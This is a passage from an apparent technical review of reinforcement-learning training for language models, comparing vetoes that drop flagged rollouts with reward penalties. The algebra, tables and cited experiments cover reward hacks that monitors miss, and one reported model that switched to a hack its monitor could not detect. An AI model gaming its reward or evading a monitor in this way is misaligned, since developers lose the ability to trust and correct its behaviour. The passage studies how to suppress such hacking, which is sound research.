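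Groups with equal rewards raise the same issue, and the evidence on dropping them conflicts. He and colleagues drop them, arguing that keeping them would increase the relative weight of the KL loss and of the entropy loss, a term that encourages varied output, and could make training less stable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO did substantially worse when the whole loss of these groups was set to zero. In its setup, the KL term compares the model with the version that wrote the batch, so once other groups have changed the model, equal-reward groups pull it back towards that version on later passes. Dropping every term for a vetoed rollout could also remove some of that restraint, so changing the veto rate may change how strongly the KL loss limits changes to the model.

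### Dividing by the old or the new count

The policy loss is an average, and a veto makes it unclear what to divide by. In the group of eight, dividing by the six eligible rollouts instead of all eight makes every remaining term a third larger.

*When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026) trains robot-control models and, in a failed rollout, masks the actions that follow the last error from which the robot did not recover. It still divides by the original number of tokens, because a smaller divisor would scale up all the remaining terms. *SafeExplorer*, which masks the steps of a recovery controller, divides by the number left after masking. That number varies from batch to batch, which introduces a small bias, but *SafeExplorer* shows that the bias shrinks in proportion to the batch size and vanishes when the controller no longer intervenes.

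If the code averages over the whole batch, the choice may matter little. AdamW, the optimiser that Wong and colleagues use, scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor largely cancels out. The choice matters more if the code averages within each group. With the new count, a group with two eligible rollouts then has as much weight as a group with eight, so each of its rollouts counts four times as much as one in the larger group. With the old count, a group loses weight as more of its rollouts are vetoed.

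Zeng and colleagues print a formula that keeps the original count of rollouts but divides each rollout's sum by its number of unmasked tokens. That number is zero for a fully masked rollout, so the code has to treat the term as zero instead of dividing. The loss used by He and colleagues averages over all the tokens in the batch, so vetoing one very long rollout changes the count of remaining tokens far more than vetoing a short one.

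### When a second network supplies the baseline

Masking a rollout in the policy loss leaves open whether PPO's second network, called the value network, should still train on it.

In *SafeExplorer*, a mask corrects the policy update, but a value network that learns across the masked steps gets inaccurate targets. On one simulated robot, HalfCheetah, the variant with such a network did worst. The method therefore calculates the value of the masked states directly. If the controller brings the robot back to safety after *k* steps, the value at the start of the recovery is the predicted value on return, multiplied by γ^*k*, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. This is accurate when both the simulator and the controller are deterministic.

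That shortcut relies on a controller taking over for part of the rollout, so it doesn't apply to a veto on a whole program. If the value network trains on vetoed hacks, it learns to predict high rewards on prompts where hacking works, and honest attempts at those prompts fall below the baseline. Masking after normalisation causes the same distortion. If the network trains only on eligible rollouts, it predicts what eligible work earns, as the group mean does when vetoed rollouts are removed before normalisation. The distortion could also last longer than in GRPO, because a value network retains what it learned from old hacks in later batches, while GRPO computes a new mean for every group.

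## What the update favours under a veto and under a penalty

Whether vetoed rewards count towards the baseline affects both the size of the advantages and the training objective. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) classifies filtering and every other change to the batch by whether the update still estimates the gradient of the intended objective or optimises a different one. A veto makes the update optimise a different objective, which can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

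### The average update

Take one prompt and average over everything the policy might write. Ignore GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and treat the baseline *b* as a fixed number. With a veto, the average update is

$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[\,e\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\,\big]$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives two parts. The first, 𝔼[*er* ∇log π], is an ordinary policy gradient with *er* in place of the reward, so it equals the gradient of 𝔼[*er*]. The second is *b* times 𝔼[*e* ∇log π], and 𝔼[*e* ∇log π] is, for the same reason, the gradient of *P*, the probability that a rollout is eligible. If *V* is the average reward of eligible rollouts, then 𝔼[*er*] = *PV*, and the product rule gives

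$$g = P\,\nabla_\theta V + (V-b)\,\nabla_\theta P$$

The first term raises the reward of eligible rollouts. The second term makes eligible rollouts more common if *V* is above the baseline and less common if it is below.

Without a veto every rollout is eligible, so *P* is always 1 and the second term vanishes. This is why a baseline normally has no effect on the average update. With a veto, a baseline can change it. Han and Hu (2026) prove in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that adding a constant to every reward also changes the average update under a related mask, which drops text whose probability differs too much between the model in training and the copy that generated it.

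If the baseline is the average reward over eligible rollouts, then *b* = *V* and only *P*∇*V* is left, where *P* affects only the size of the step. The update raises reward among eligible rollouts and gives no credit for being eligible. A policy with only 1% of its rollouts eligible, all of them successful, has the same *V* as a policy whose rollouts are all eligible and successful.

If the baseline is the average over all rollouts, the second term stays, with the coefficient *V* − 𝔼[*r*]. Hacks tend to score above average, so excluding them makes *V* lower than 𝔼[*r*]. The coefficient is then negative, and the update pushes *towards* the vetoed behaviour. Attempts that hit a length limit tend to score below average, so excluding them makes the coefficient positive, and the update pushes away from running over the limit.

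In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) derived both results for cut-off rollouts and compared the two baselines in PPO. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. In one run they excluded cut-off rollouts from both the policy update and the value network's training, so the network learned to predict *V*. Reward among finished rollouts rose, but the share of cut-off rollouts approached 100% and overall reward stayed low. In another run they excluded them from the policy update only, so the network learned to predict 𝔼[*r*]. This run had fewer cut-off rollouts and the highest overall reward, although truncation spiked and reward dropped near step 160. A third run, with no filter, collapsed repeatedly. These were single runs, but the results match the algebra, and He and colleagues saw a similar pattern with GRPO.

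For hacks, the same term works against the developer. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) let flagged rollouts train only a set of extra parameters, which they delete after training. For the new parameters they keep, a flag therefore works like a veto. With GRPO's usual baseline, the unflagged rollouts had a negative advantage on average, which made the final model less stable. They therefore computed the baseline from unflagged rollouts only. They argue that this leaves the learned policy roughly unchanged on average, because a policy gradient doesn't depend on its baseline. That is true of a sum over all rollouts, but the parameters they keep receive only the unflagged part of the sum, which does depend on the baseline.

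A penalty of *k* keeps every rollout in the sum. The update is an ordinary policy gradient for a new reward, and it raises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - k\,P(e=0)$$

The baseline has no effect on the average again, and being eligible is worth *k* points.

A veto works differently in fine-tuning on accepted samples than in GRPO. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and training uses only rollouts that are both successful and eligible. Each has a weight of 1 and there is no baseline, so the average update is the gradient of 𝔼[*er*], the probability that a rollout is accepted. If the loss averages over accepted samples only, the update is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability, which has the same direction. In both cases, a vetoed success is worth the same as a failure. Yu's experiment with tool-calling agents used this kind of veto, and it discouraged forbidden calls on average, because imitating the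 accepted rollouts takes probability from all the others.

### The reward a vetoed rollout in effect receives

A rollout whose reward equals the baseline has an advantage of zero, and a vetoed rollout also contributes zero, so on average vetoing a rollout is equivalent to keeping it and setting its reward to the baseline. Removing a hack before normalisation in effect gives it the average reward of eligible rollouts. Masking it after normalisation gives it the average reward of all rollouts, which the hacks themselves have raised. Fine-tuning on accepted samples gives it a reward of zero, and a penalty gives it *r* − *k*.

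A small example shows what difference this makes. Its numbers are invented and serve only to illustrate the algebra. Suppose a policy can write three answers to a prompt: an honest success with probability 0.2 and reward 1, a failure with probability 0.5 and reward 0, and a hack with probability 0.3 and reward 1. The monitor flags every hack and nothing else. Each answer has its own adjustable score *z*, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises *e* (here the mathematical constant) to the power of each score and divides by the total. For a small step, the change in an answer's probability is

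$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\Big(\Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j\Big)$$

An answer therefore becomes more likely if its score rises by more than the average score does. The table gives the first-order change in each probability per unit of step size.

| Treatment | Hack's effective reward | Honest success | Failure | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | +0.032 | −0.095 | +0.063 |
| Masking after normalisation | 0.5 | +0.036 | −0.064 | +0.028 |
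| Removal before normalisation | 0.29 | +0.037 | −0.050 | +0.013 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0 | +0.039 | −0.032 | −0.007 |
| Penalty of 2 | −1 | +0.046 | +0.031 | −0.077 |

Under both vetoes the hack becomes more likely, even though the monitor is perfect and no hack enters the update. In the simpler case, removal before normalisation, the average reward of eligible answers is 0.2/0.7, or 0.286, so a success has an advantage of 0.714 and a failure −0.286. Multiplying each advantage by the answer's probability gives the change in its score, which is +0.143 for the success and −0.143 for the failure. The hack's score doesn't change. But failures are more common than successes, so the probability-weighted average score falls by 0.043, and the hack's probability rises by 0.3 × 0.043, or 0.013. The probability of success rises by 0.037, and that of failure falls by 0.050.

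Masking after normalisation adds another 0.015 to the hack's probability, through the term that pushes towards vetoed behaviour.

Training shifts probability between a language model's tokens in a similar way. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that training against a token in a wrong answer raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already are. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves a related result for a model with a few dominant options: when an update makes one of them less likely, most of the lost probability goes to the others. A hack that is already a common alternative to failing is therefore likely to gain probability. Similarly, *ExPO* (2025) concludes that training against wrong answers won't help much unless the model already gives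 the right ones a high probability.

Whether the hack's probability rises or falls depends on how good the model is at the task. If successes had a probability of 0.5 and failures 0.2, removal before normalisation would lower the hack's probability by 0.013. The rise is also limited, because the hack's score stays fixed while the success's score rises as fast as the failure's falls. The hack's probability peaks at about 0.32, when successes have become as common as failures, and then declines. If the hack had started at 0.1%, with successes at 20% and failures making up the rest, its probability would never have exceeded about 0.13%. Under a perfect veto, a hack could therefore gain some of the probability that failures lose, but in this model a rare hack could not become dominant.

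In the example, each point taken off the hack's reward reduces the change in its probability by about 0.07. A penalty of 0.71 has the same average effect as a veto that removes the hack before normalisation, so a penalty must be larger than that to restrain the hack more than this veto does. The update makes the hack less likely only when the penalty exceeds 0.9.

The last row shows a side effect of a heavy penalty. The penalty lowers the average reward to −0.1, so an honest failure, at 0, is above average and becomes more likely along with the success. This doesn't interfere with suppressing hacks, but part of the update now teaches the model to fail honestly rather than to solve the problem.

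### When the monitor misses some hacks

Now suppose the monitor catches only a share *q* of hacks, at random. With a veto, a hack escapes with probability 1 − *q* and enters the update with its full advantage. The average push on a hack is

$$(1-q)(r-b)$$

which is positive whenever hacks beat the baseline, at any recall below 100%. Higher recall weakens the push but can't reverse it. With a penalty, the average push is

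$$r - qk - b$$

which becomes negative once *k* exceeds (*r* − *b*)/*q*.

With a reward of 1, a baseline of 0.3, a recall of 90% and a penalty of 1, the push is +0.07 under the veto and −0.2 under the penalty. At a recall of 30%, the push is positive under both (+0.49 and +0.4), and the penalty would have to exceed 2.3 to make its push negative. These figures hold the baseline at 0.3 for simplicity, but in a real run penalties would lower it and missed hacks would raise it.

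Hacking may not take over even when the update gives it a positive push, because hacks compete with honest successes. If the monitor makes no false positives, a veto with 90% recall reinforces each honest success ten times as strongly, on average, as each hack. If the model learns to solve the problem first, the baseline climbs towards 1 and the push on hacks shrinks towards zero. If it can't solve the problem, the few hacks the monitor misses are the only successes in their groups, so the update reinforces only them. Wong and colleagues found that models trained on easier puzzles hacked less often and later, which is consistent with this explanation, though they saw the same tendency in runs without a monitor.

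They also calculate the effect of a penalty using the rewards from their own task. To simulate a 90%-accurate monitor, they took the true labels and flipped one in ten at random. With a penalty of 3.0, a caught hack is worth 0.5 and a missed one 3.5, so the average reward for hacking is 0.8. The average for an honest attempt is higher, at about 1.25, assuming the model solves about 35% of puzzles, as it typically did when hacking emerged. That figure matches 0.2 + 3*p*, where *p* is the chance of solving the puzzle, if one honest attempt in ten loses 3.0 to a false flag. By this formula, hacking is still worth more on puzzles that the model solves less than 20% of the time. A veto favours hacking more than the penalty does on every puzzle, because a missed hack still counts for the full 3.5.

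The assumption that errors are random favours the penalty. Real monitors tend to miss particular kinds of hack, which makes a single recall figure misleading. In one of Ward and colleagues' small environments, a model answers simple questions and earns extra reward for adding the word "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor flags the first three but never "indeed". For "indeed", *q* is zero and both formulas reduce to *r* − *b*, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. When they trained a larger model on arithmetic puzzles, using a monitor with this kind of blind spot, the model switched from the hack the monitor could detect to one it could not, and the size of the penalty made little difference.

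### When the monitor flags honest work

The opposite error is flagging an acceptable rollout. Suppose an honest success with a reward of 1 is flagged, and the baseline is again 0.3. A veto removes the rollout and its advantage of +0.7 from the update, so the model misses one good example. A penalty of 1 lowers the reward to 0 and the advantage to −0.3, so the update makes a correct answer less likely.

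If false flags are rare and random, the difference on average is small. At a false positive rate of 5%, the average push on an honest success is 0.665 under the veto and 0.65 under the penalty. But a rate that low is hard to combine with high recall. Wong and colleagues had set their probe's three thresholds for rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on validation data from other tasks. On labelled programs from the coding task, the rates were 0.8%, 9.6% and 39.7%, with recalls of 13%, 51% and 88%. Putting those figures into the formulas, with the same rewards of 1 and baseline of 0.3, gives the following average pushes:

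| | Recall | False positive rate | Veto | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack, strict threshold | 13% | | +0.61 | +0.57 | +0.44 |
| Hack, standard threshold | 51% | | +0.34 | +0.19 | −0.32 |
| Hack, loose threshold | 88% | | +0.08 | −0.18 | −1.06 |
| Honest success, strict threshold | | 0.8% | +0.69 | +0.69 | +0.68 |
| Honest success, standard threshold | | 9.6% | +0.63 | +0.60 | +0.51 |
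| Honest success, loose threshold | | 39.7% | +0.42 | +0.30 | −0.09 |

At the strict threshold, the choice between a veto and a penalty hardly matters because the probe misses most hacks. At the loose threshold, a penalty of 1 is enough to discourage hacks, but a penalty of 2 also discourages honest successes. A veto can reduce the reinforcement of honest successes to zero if all of them are flagged, but it cannot make it negative, because flagged rollouts are left out of the update and the rest are still reinforced. In this arithmetic, the best combination is a penalty of 2 at the standard threshold, which discourages hacks and still reinforces honest successes at more than two-thirds of full strength. That result depends on the probe's errors being random and its recall holding up during training, and neither is safe to assume.

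False flags also do more damage when they fall on one style of answer. A monitor might flag every program that prints its own test results, including correct ones. A penalty would then train the model directly against that style. A veto would avoid that, but it would still reinforce only correct programs written in other styles. The flagged style would therefore still tend to become less common, though the effect would be weaker than under a penalty.

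A negative weight on a good rollout may also make other good rollouts less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that GRPO training on mathematics questions raised the probability of some correct answers very little, and these tended to belong to questions where the wrong answers were partly right. Training against a whole answer lowers the probability of its good steps as well as its bad ones. An honest program penalised by mistake is an extreme case, since every step in it may be good and other correct programs will share many of those steps.

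### What the algebra leaves out

The derivation averages over everything the policy could write, but a real update uses a small group in which each rollout's own reward is part of the mean. Han and Hu show that subtracting the group mean gives the same result as subtracting the mean of the *other* rollouts' rewards and multiplying the difference by (*G* − 1)/*G*. When the baseline covers only the *n* eligible rollouts, the factor is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which halves the update when two rollouts are eligible and makes it zero when only one is. The factor doesn't change the average direction of the update for a single prompt, but across prompts it reduces the influence of those where the monitor flags the most rollouts.

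Other details of how the update is computed from a small group can change the objective itself. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a series of objectives numbered by order. Its basic estimator, with *N* rollouts per group, follows the gradient of the objective of order *N*. Subtracting a baseline, and setting the update to zero when every rollout fails, makes it follow the gradient of the objective of order *N* − 1 instead. Dividing by the standard deviation also means that a larger penalty shrinks the advantages of honest rollouts, as it did in the group of eight, because the penalty spreads the rewards further apart.

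The three-answer policy has a separate score for each answer, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that a negative update on one response can also change the model's confidence in others. A hack that includes a serious attempt at the problem shares text with honest successes, so reinforcing those successes could make the hack more likely too, even under a perfect veto and when successes outnumber failures. The signs in the tables could therefore differ in a real model.

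The algebra applies to the first step on a fresh batch, before clipping has any effect. On later steps, the clip limits the effect of the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the rollout was written. Han and Hu show that when this ratio is limited for each token, as in GRPO, subtracting the group mean generally leaves a bias, with or without a veto. Score centering, a correction they credit to Marek and Ryabinin (2026), subtracts at each token the limited update's average over all possible next tokens. This is practical because the vocabulary is finite. The same correction for an eligibility veto would require an average over all possible rollouts, since the flag depends on the whole text.

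## Vetoes on quality: flawed reasoning, cut-off attempts and unreliable signals

A false flag does less harm under a veto than under a penalty, so a veto should suit monitors that make many mistakes, as monitors of reasoning quality do. Ye and colleagues found flawed reasoning behind 26% of a mathematics model's correct answers. They tried filtering rollouts with such a monitor and, separately, adding its scores to the reward.

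### Filtering correct answers by their reasoning

The monitor is a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In these experiments every new line counts as a step. The filter is called PROF (process consistency filter), and its standard setting works like this:

1. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, twice as many as the update will use.
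2. A program checks each final answer, and the process reward model scores every step. The average over the steps is the answer's process score. A correct answer written as a single step, or in 30 steps or more, loses 10 points, which sends it to the bottom of the ranking.
3. PROF separates the correct answers from the wrong ones and decides how many of each to keep, as close to two and two as the group allows.
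4. Among the correct answers, it keeps those with the highest process scores. A variant called PROF-POS picks the wrong answers at random. PROF-BOTH keeps the wrong answers with the *lowest* process scores, because a wrong answer made of mostly sound steps is a poor example of what to avoid.
5. GRPO trains on the four answers that remain.

If five answers are correct and three are wrong, PROF keeps two of each. If only one is correct, PROF keeps it however bad its reasoning is, along with three wrong ones. Whether PROF keeps an answer therefore depends partly on its reward and partly on the rest of the group, so PROF isn't a pure veto. But the correct answers all have the same reward, so among them only the process score determines which ones PROF keeps.

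The monitor is not very accurate. In a sample of 2,000 answers, dropping the lower-scoring half of the correct answers removed 65.88% of the correct answers with flawed reasoning, whereas dropping half at random would have removed 50%. Since about 26% of the correct answers were flawed, the filter must have dropped roughly 44% of the sound ones, and about 18% of the answers it kept were still flawed.

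Even so, the filter raised accuracy. Ye and colleagues compare it with a method they call Blend, which multiplies the same process score by 0.8 and adds the result to the reward. The accuracies are percentages averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | GRPO | Blend | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
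| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Adding the process score to the reward, as Blend does, made every model worse than ignoring the score. On the 7B model, Blend's answers grew longer and less varied because the model had learned to raise the average score with many repetitive steps. In PROF, a high process score gets a correct answer included in the update, but it doesn't increase that answer's reward and can't make a wrong answer count as correct.

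The damage was greatest on Llama. The process reward model came from the Qwen family, so its scores were probably less reliable on Llama's responses, which differ in style. PROF-BOTH also fell below GRPO on Llama, while PROF-POS, which ignores the process scores of wrong answers, stayed above it. When Ye and colleagues used a smaller, weaker process reward model with the 7B model, PROF-POS still scored 51.0% and Blend 47.5%.

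Some of PROF's advantage could come from sampling eight answers where GRPO samples four, so Ye and colleagues also ran both methods with 16 answers per prompt, training GRPO on all 16 and PROF on eight. With equal estimated compute, PROF's gain was almost two points larger. Filtering at random barely improved on GRPO. The process score also helped RAFT++, which imitates only correct answers. Its average rose from 37.75% to 39.29% when PROF chose four of the eight rollouts.

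These results favour a filter over a graded bonus that the model can keep raising. They don't cover a fixed penalty on answers that the monitor flags, which would give the model less incentive to keep improving its monitor score. Filtering still leaves some of that incentive, because answers with high monitor scores enter the update more often. When Ye and colleagues sampled more answers but still trained on four, which made the selection stricter, accuracy rose and then fell.

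The effect on reasoning itself was modest. Claude found flaws in 8% of the correct test answers after GRPO and in 6% after PROF. Most of the drop from 26% came with ordinary GRPO, though the 26% comes from a different sample of answers. The difference was clearer on a second measure. Ye and colleagues took problems that both models had solved, restarted the solutions eight times from each intermediate step, and counted how often the continuations reached the right answer. Continuations from PROF's steps did so more often on all five benchmarks, by between 9% and 37%.

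### Attempts that reach the length limit

A model that reaches the length limit halfway through a sound solution has no answer to grade, and the attempt is usually scored as a failure. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that this gives the model a misleading signal about whether its reasoning was valid. It uses "overlong filtering", which masks the loss on these rollouts. Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% on the AIME 2024 competition when trained with plain GRPO, and 36% when the filter was added.

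*DAPO* also proposes a penalty called "soft overlong punishment", which subtracts nothing from the reward for answers of up to 16,384 tokens, then a steadily growing amount that reaches 1 at the limit of 20,480. Before the penalty, correct answers receive a reward of 1 and all others −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway between those lengths, ends up with 0.5. The score rose from 38% to 41% when this penalty was added, and to 50% after two further changes.

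Later users got different results from the filter, depending partly on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared training with and without it at four successive limits. The filter helped noticeably at 8,000 tokens, a limit that about 30% of answers exceeded at first. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000 it did harm, and the model trained without it scored 1.2 points higher on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and 1.5 and 2.9 points higher on two versions of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

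The filter's benefit should shrink as fewer answers reach the limit and get filtered out, but that doesn't explain why the filter became harmful. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* attributes the reversal to the model trained without it learning to reason concisely enough to fit the space available. That model kept its lead even when the test allowed 64,000 tokens, though on AIME the lead was then only 0.3 to 0.6 points.

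The result at 8,000 tokens conflicts with that of He and colleagues, who found no lasting gain from either form of masking at the same limit. In their unmasked training, the model first learned to write shorter answers. For about 100 steps, overall accuracy rose mainly because fewer answers were cut off, while accuracy among the finished answers dropped sharply. By the end of that stage, one of their models used about 5,400 tokens per answer instead of 12,500 and scored about as well on AIME 2024 with a generous limit. The two projects started from different models, and it is unclear from their results which difference mattered.

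A developer can also mask only some cut-off attempts. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), on models that write code, masks a cut-off response only if its answer isn't wrong and its text doesn't repeat itself. Masking every cut-off response made performance rise quickly and then decline. Selective masking was more stable and ended with higher performance, which suggests that runaway repetition should stay in the update, where its low reward can discourage it.

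### The objection that deployment has no filter

kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, argues that developers shouldn't mask such attempts at all. The argument starts from a fact about deployment: users receive whatever the model writes, and nobody removes the long or repetitive answers first. A model trained only on a selected part of its behaviour is therefore optimised for conditions it will never meet.

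This is plainly right for repetition, but for length it depends on the limit. If training stops answers at 8,000 tokens and users allow 32,000, many of the excluded attempts would have succeeded in deployment. Scoring them as failures then also creates a mismatch between training and deployment. The results in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* fit this, since the filter helped most when the training limit was far below the 32,000 tokens allowed in testing, and hurt when the two were equal.

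kalomaze then argues that exclusion cannot discourage anything, because masking "is the absence of pressure." That is true of the masked rollout's own term in the update, but if its low reward stays in the baseline, the update still favours finished rollouts.

kalomaze knows that *DAPO* computes advantages before masking, but counts this as a second source of bias. For attempts with low rewards, it is the part that pushes in the wanted direction.

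This push is weak, however. If we again leave out the division by the standard deviation, the average push from masking after normalisation equals the push from scoring the same attempts as failures, multiplied by the share of rollouts that reach the limit. If a quarter of rollouts reach the limit, the push is a quarter as strong. If only 2% do, it is a fiftieth as strong, so the last few overlong answers may never disappear. If the developer removes the rollouts before normalisation, there is no push and the objection holds in full.

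The objection also covers hard problems, which tend to need longer reasoning. A filter on length removes more of their rollouts, so kalomaze expects the model to get worse at them. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts at a hard problem reach the limit and the other four finish correctly. If the developer removes the 12 before normalisation, the four remaining rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from its successes. If the developer masks them after normalisation, each success gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as with no veto. The decline kalomaze predicts therefore depends on whether the developer includes the cut-off attempts when computing the baseline.

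Scoring the long attempts as failures wouldn't necessarily teach the model to solve hard problems either. If all 16 attempts reach the limit, they all earn the same reward and the group contributes nothing to the update, with or without a veto. A length ramp could still favour the shorter attempts in a group where some finish, but the developer has to raise the limit to get correct long solutions for the model to learn from.

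As evidence, kalomaze cites Open-R1, a Hugging Face project to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in the open. Its developers called overlong filtering essential to stability, then found that rewards rose while test scores fell. They suspected a mismatch between training and test conditions, or in the difficulty of the problems, and later reported that larger batches had stopped the decline in test scores. But in the published curves, kalomaze sees some runs with larger batches declining or starting to decline. kalomaze concedes that this doesn't prove masking was at fault, because the data and batch size differed between runs and the developers used ordinary GRPO without newer corrections for reused samples. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* provides better evidence because it compares runs that differ only in the mask, and it found that the effect of masking depended on the length limit.

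kalomaze would accept almost any alternative: scoring the attempts as failures, using *DAPO*'s length ramp alone, or first fine-tuning the model on shorter solutions. The documentation of verl, the training library on which *DAPO* runs, gives this some support. In a passage that kalomaze quotes, it states that most of *DAPO*'s experiments, including the best one, ran without the filter because it overlaps with the length penalty. kalomaze's point is that the two do different things. The ramp makes a short correct answer worth more than a long correct one, which a mask does not do. Many public implementations nevertheless keep the mask and leave out the ramp.

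The same argument applies to PROF. When it excludes a correct answer for bad reasoning, it does not directly train the model to avoid such answers, and users might still see them. That may be one reason flawed reasoning became only slightly rarer than under GRPO.

### What open training reports did in 2026

Excluding overlong attempts was still common in 2026. *Rufus-Air* masks the loss on any response that reaches the length limit. In its training on programming problems, between 11% and 28% of the responses at each step reached a limit of 64,000 tokens as the model's answers grew longer. After 23 steps the developers doubled the limit to 128,000, and the share fell below 0.1%, so the mask hardly affected the rest of the run. Reward had risen from 0.26 to 0.34 before the change and later reached 0.42, though more training may account for some of the later gain.

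Raising the length limit addresses the worry about hard problems most directly, because the long attempts return to training with real grades. It also takes a lot of compute. A developer without enough compute for a longer limit has to choose between teaching the model to be brief and leaving the long attempts out.

The same question arises when agents run out of turns or time. *Orchard* (2026), an open framework for training agents, aborts rollouts that exceed their budget and excludes all their turns from training. Zeng and colleagues also masked unfinished research attempts, but kept those attempts' low rewards in the baseline.

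In PPO, Zhou and colleagues leave overlong attempts out of the policy update but still train the value network on them. Their full method stayed stable on programming, mathematics and search tasks, and its best scores were 14.89%, 2.28% and 9.47% higher than PPO's in relative terms. The method also makes two changes to how the value network learns, so the filter accounts for only part of those gains.

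### When the sampling and training programs disagree

Even a good, correctly graded rollout can be unsafe to learn from if the software has its probabilities wrong. Large training runs use a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, to write the rollouts and a separate training engine to compute the update. Given the same parameters, each token's probability should be the same in both engines, but the values differ slightly because the engines use different low-level code and add up rounded numbers in a different order.

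*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured these differences in a small Qwen model. The average gap was tiny, but for a few tokens the log-probabilities differed by almost 1, so one program assigned the token nearly 2.7 times the probability that the other did. To test whether this matters, the researchers built VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly.

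With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics started to deteriorate after step 280, and its score on AIME 2024 problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact and otherwise the same set-up, the score rose to 0.534.

Most developers can't replace their inference engine with a slower one, so they correct for the mismatch afterwards. One correction is a veto. For each token, let *ρ* be the probability under the training engine divided by the probability under the inference engine, both computed before the update. The quantity

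$$\rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

is zero when the two agree and positive when they don't. The software adds it up over the rollout and discards the rollout if the total exceeds a threshold. Combined with a cap on how much any single token's ratio can scale its loss, this veto kept training close to the VeXact run. A veto based on how far the *current* model had moved from the inference engine did less well, because it partly measured the learning that training was supposed to produce.

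This is a pure eligibility veto, since the flag doesn't depend on the reward. kalomaze's objection is weaker here, because a rounding disagreement isn't a behaviour that users see or that a developer wants to discourage. The veto can still be biased against long rollouts, because a sum over tokens grows with length and is more likely to exceed a fixed threshold. Hard problems may again lose more of their attempts as a result.

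According to the study, rejection may also throw away useful rollouts, and the threshold is largely guesswork without an exact engine for comparison. *Rufus-Air* samples with 8-bit numbers and trains with 16-bit ones, and it corrects for the difference by capping the tokens' correction weights.

Training can discard many rollouts without losing accuracy. *CARM* (2026) compared several rules for masking whole responses. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, two of the rules masked about 55% of responses and still scored 18 to 20 points higher on AIME than training without a mask. On a 9-billion-parameter model, the same two rules masked about 52% and gained 3.6 and 7.1 points. Their masked shares on the larger model differed by less than half a percentage point, so which responses a rule excludes matters more than how many. *CARM* adds that the excluded responses may still have contained useful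 information.

### When the sign of the advantage is doubtful

In training from human feedback, the reward comes from a model that learned to predict which of two answers people prefer. The model's errors do the most harm when they change the sign of an advantage, because the update then reinforces a bad answer or suppresses a good one. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) propose a method called SignCert-PO in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It estimates how easily each sign could flip and weights the rollouts accordingly.

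A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, *h*, and its last layer computes a weighted sum of them. SignCert-PO asks how much those final weights would have to change before the answer's advantage changed sign. The smallest such change is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{|A_i|}{\lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert}$$

where *A* is the advantage, here the reward minus the group mean without division by the standard deviation, *h̄* is the average of *h* over the group, and the double bars denote distance. A sign is fragile if the advantage is small, or if the answer looks very different to the reward model from the others in its group. The method then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a cut-off that the developer sets through a percentile of the batch.

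| Δ compared with the cut-off | Weight on the advantage |
|---|---|
| Four times as large | 0.75 |
| Twice as large | 0.5 |
| Equal | 0 |
| Half as large | −1 |

The method excludes a rollout from the update, as a veto would, only if the rollout is exactly at the cut-off. It reduces the influence of rollouts above the cut-off and reverses the update for those below it, because Ono and colleagues let the weight become negative. In one set of tests, they put the cut-off at the 40th percentile, which means that 40% of the answers in a batch push the model in the opposite direction from the one their reward implies.

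The measure of success was how often a larger reward model, used in place of human judges, scored the trained model's answer higher than one written by a person. On summaries from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, SignCert-PO won 60.0% of comparisons, and Dr. GRPO, the version of GRPO without the standard deviation, won 21.0%. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of six settings. In the sixth, summaries from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it won 66.0%, compared with 66.9% for Dr. GRPO and 78.3% for a method that changes how the reward model is trained.

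Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings using the larger model's verdicts, which a developer without a trusted second judge couldn't do. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, and when that penalty was very small, its quality collapsed along with Dr. GRPO's. The win rates support giving doubtful rollouts less weight, but they come from a method that reverses some of them, so they don't show how well simply leaving those rollouts out would work.

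## Vetoes on unsafe actions

A reward can be correct even when nobody wants the rollout repeated. For example, an agent may complete its task of paying a bill but also send money to a stranger. Researchers first studied whether agents should learn from such experience in work on robots that a human sometimes has to stop.

### Interruptions

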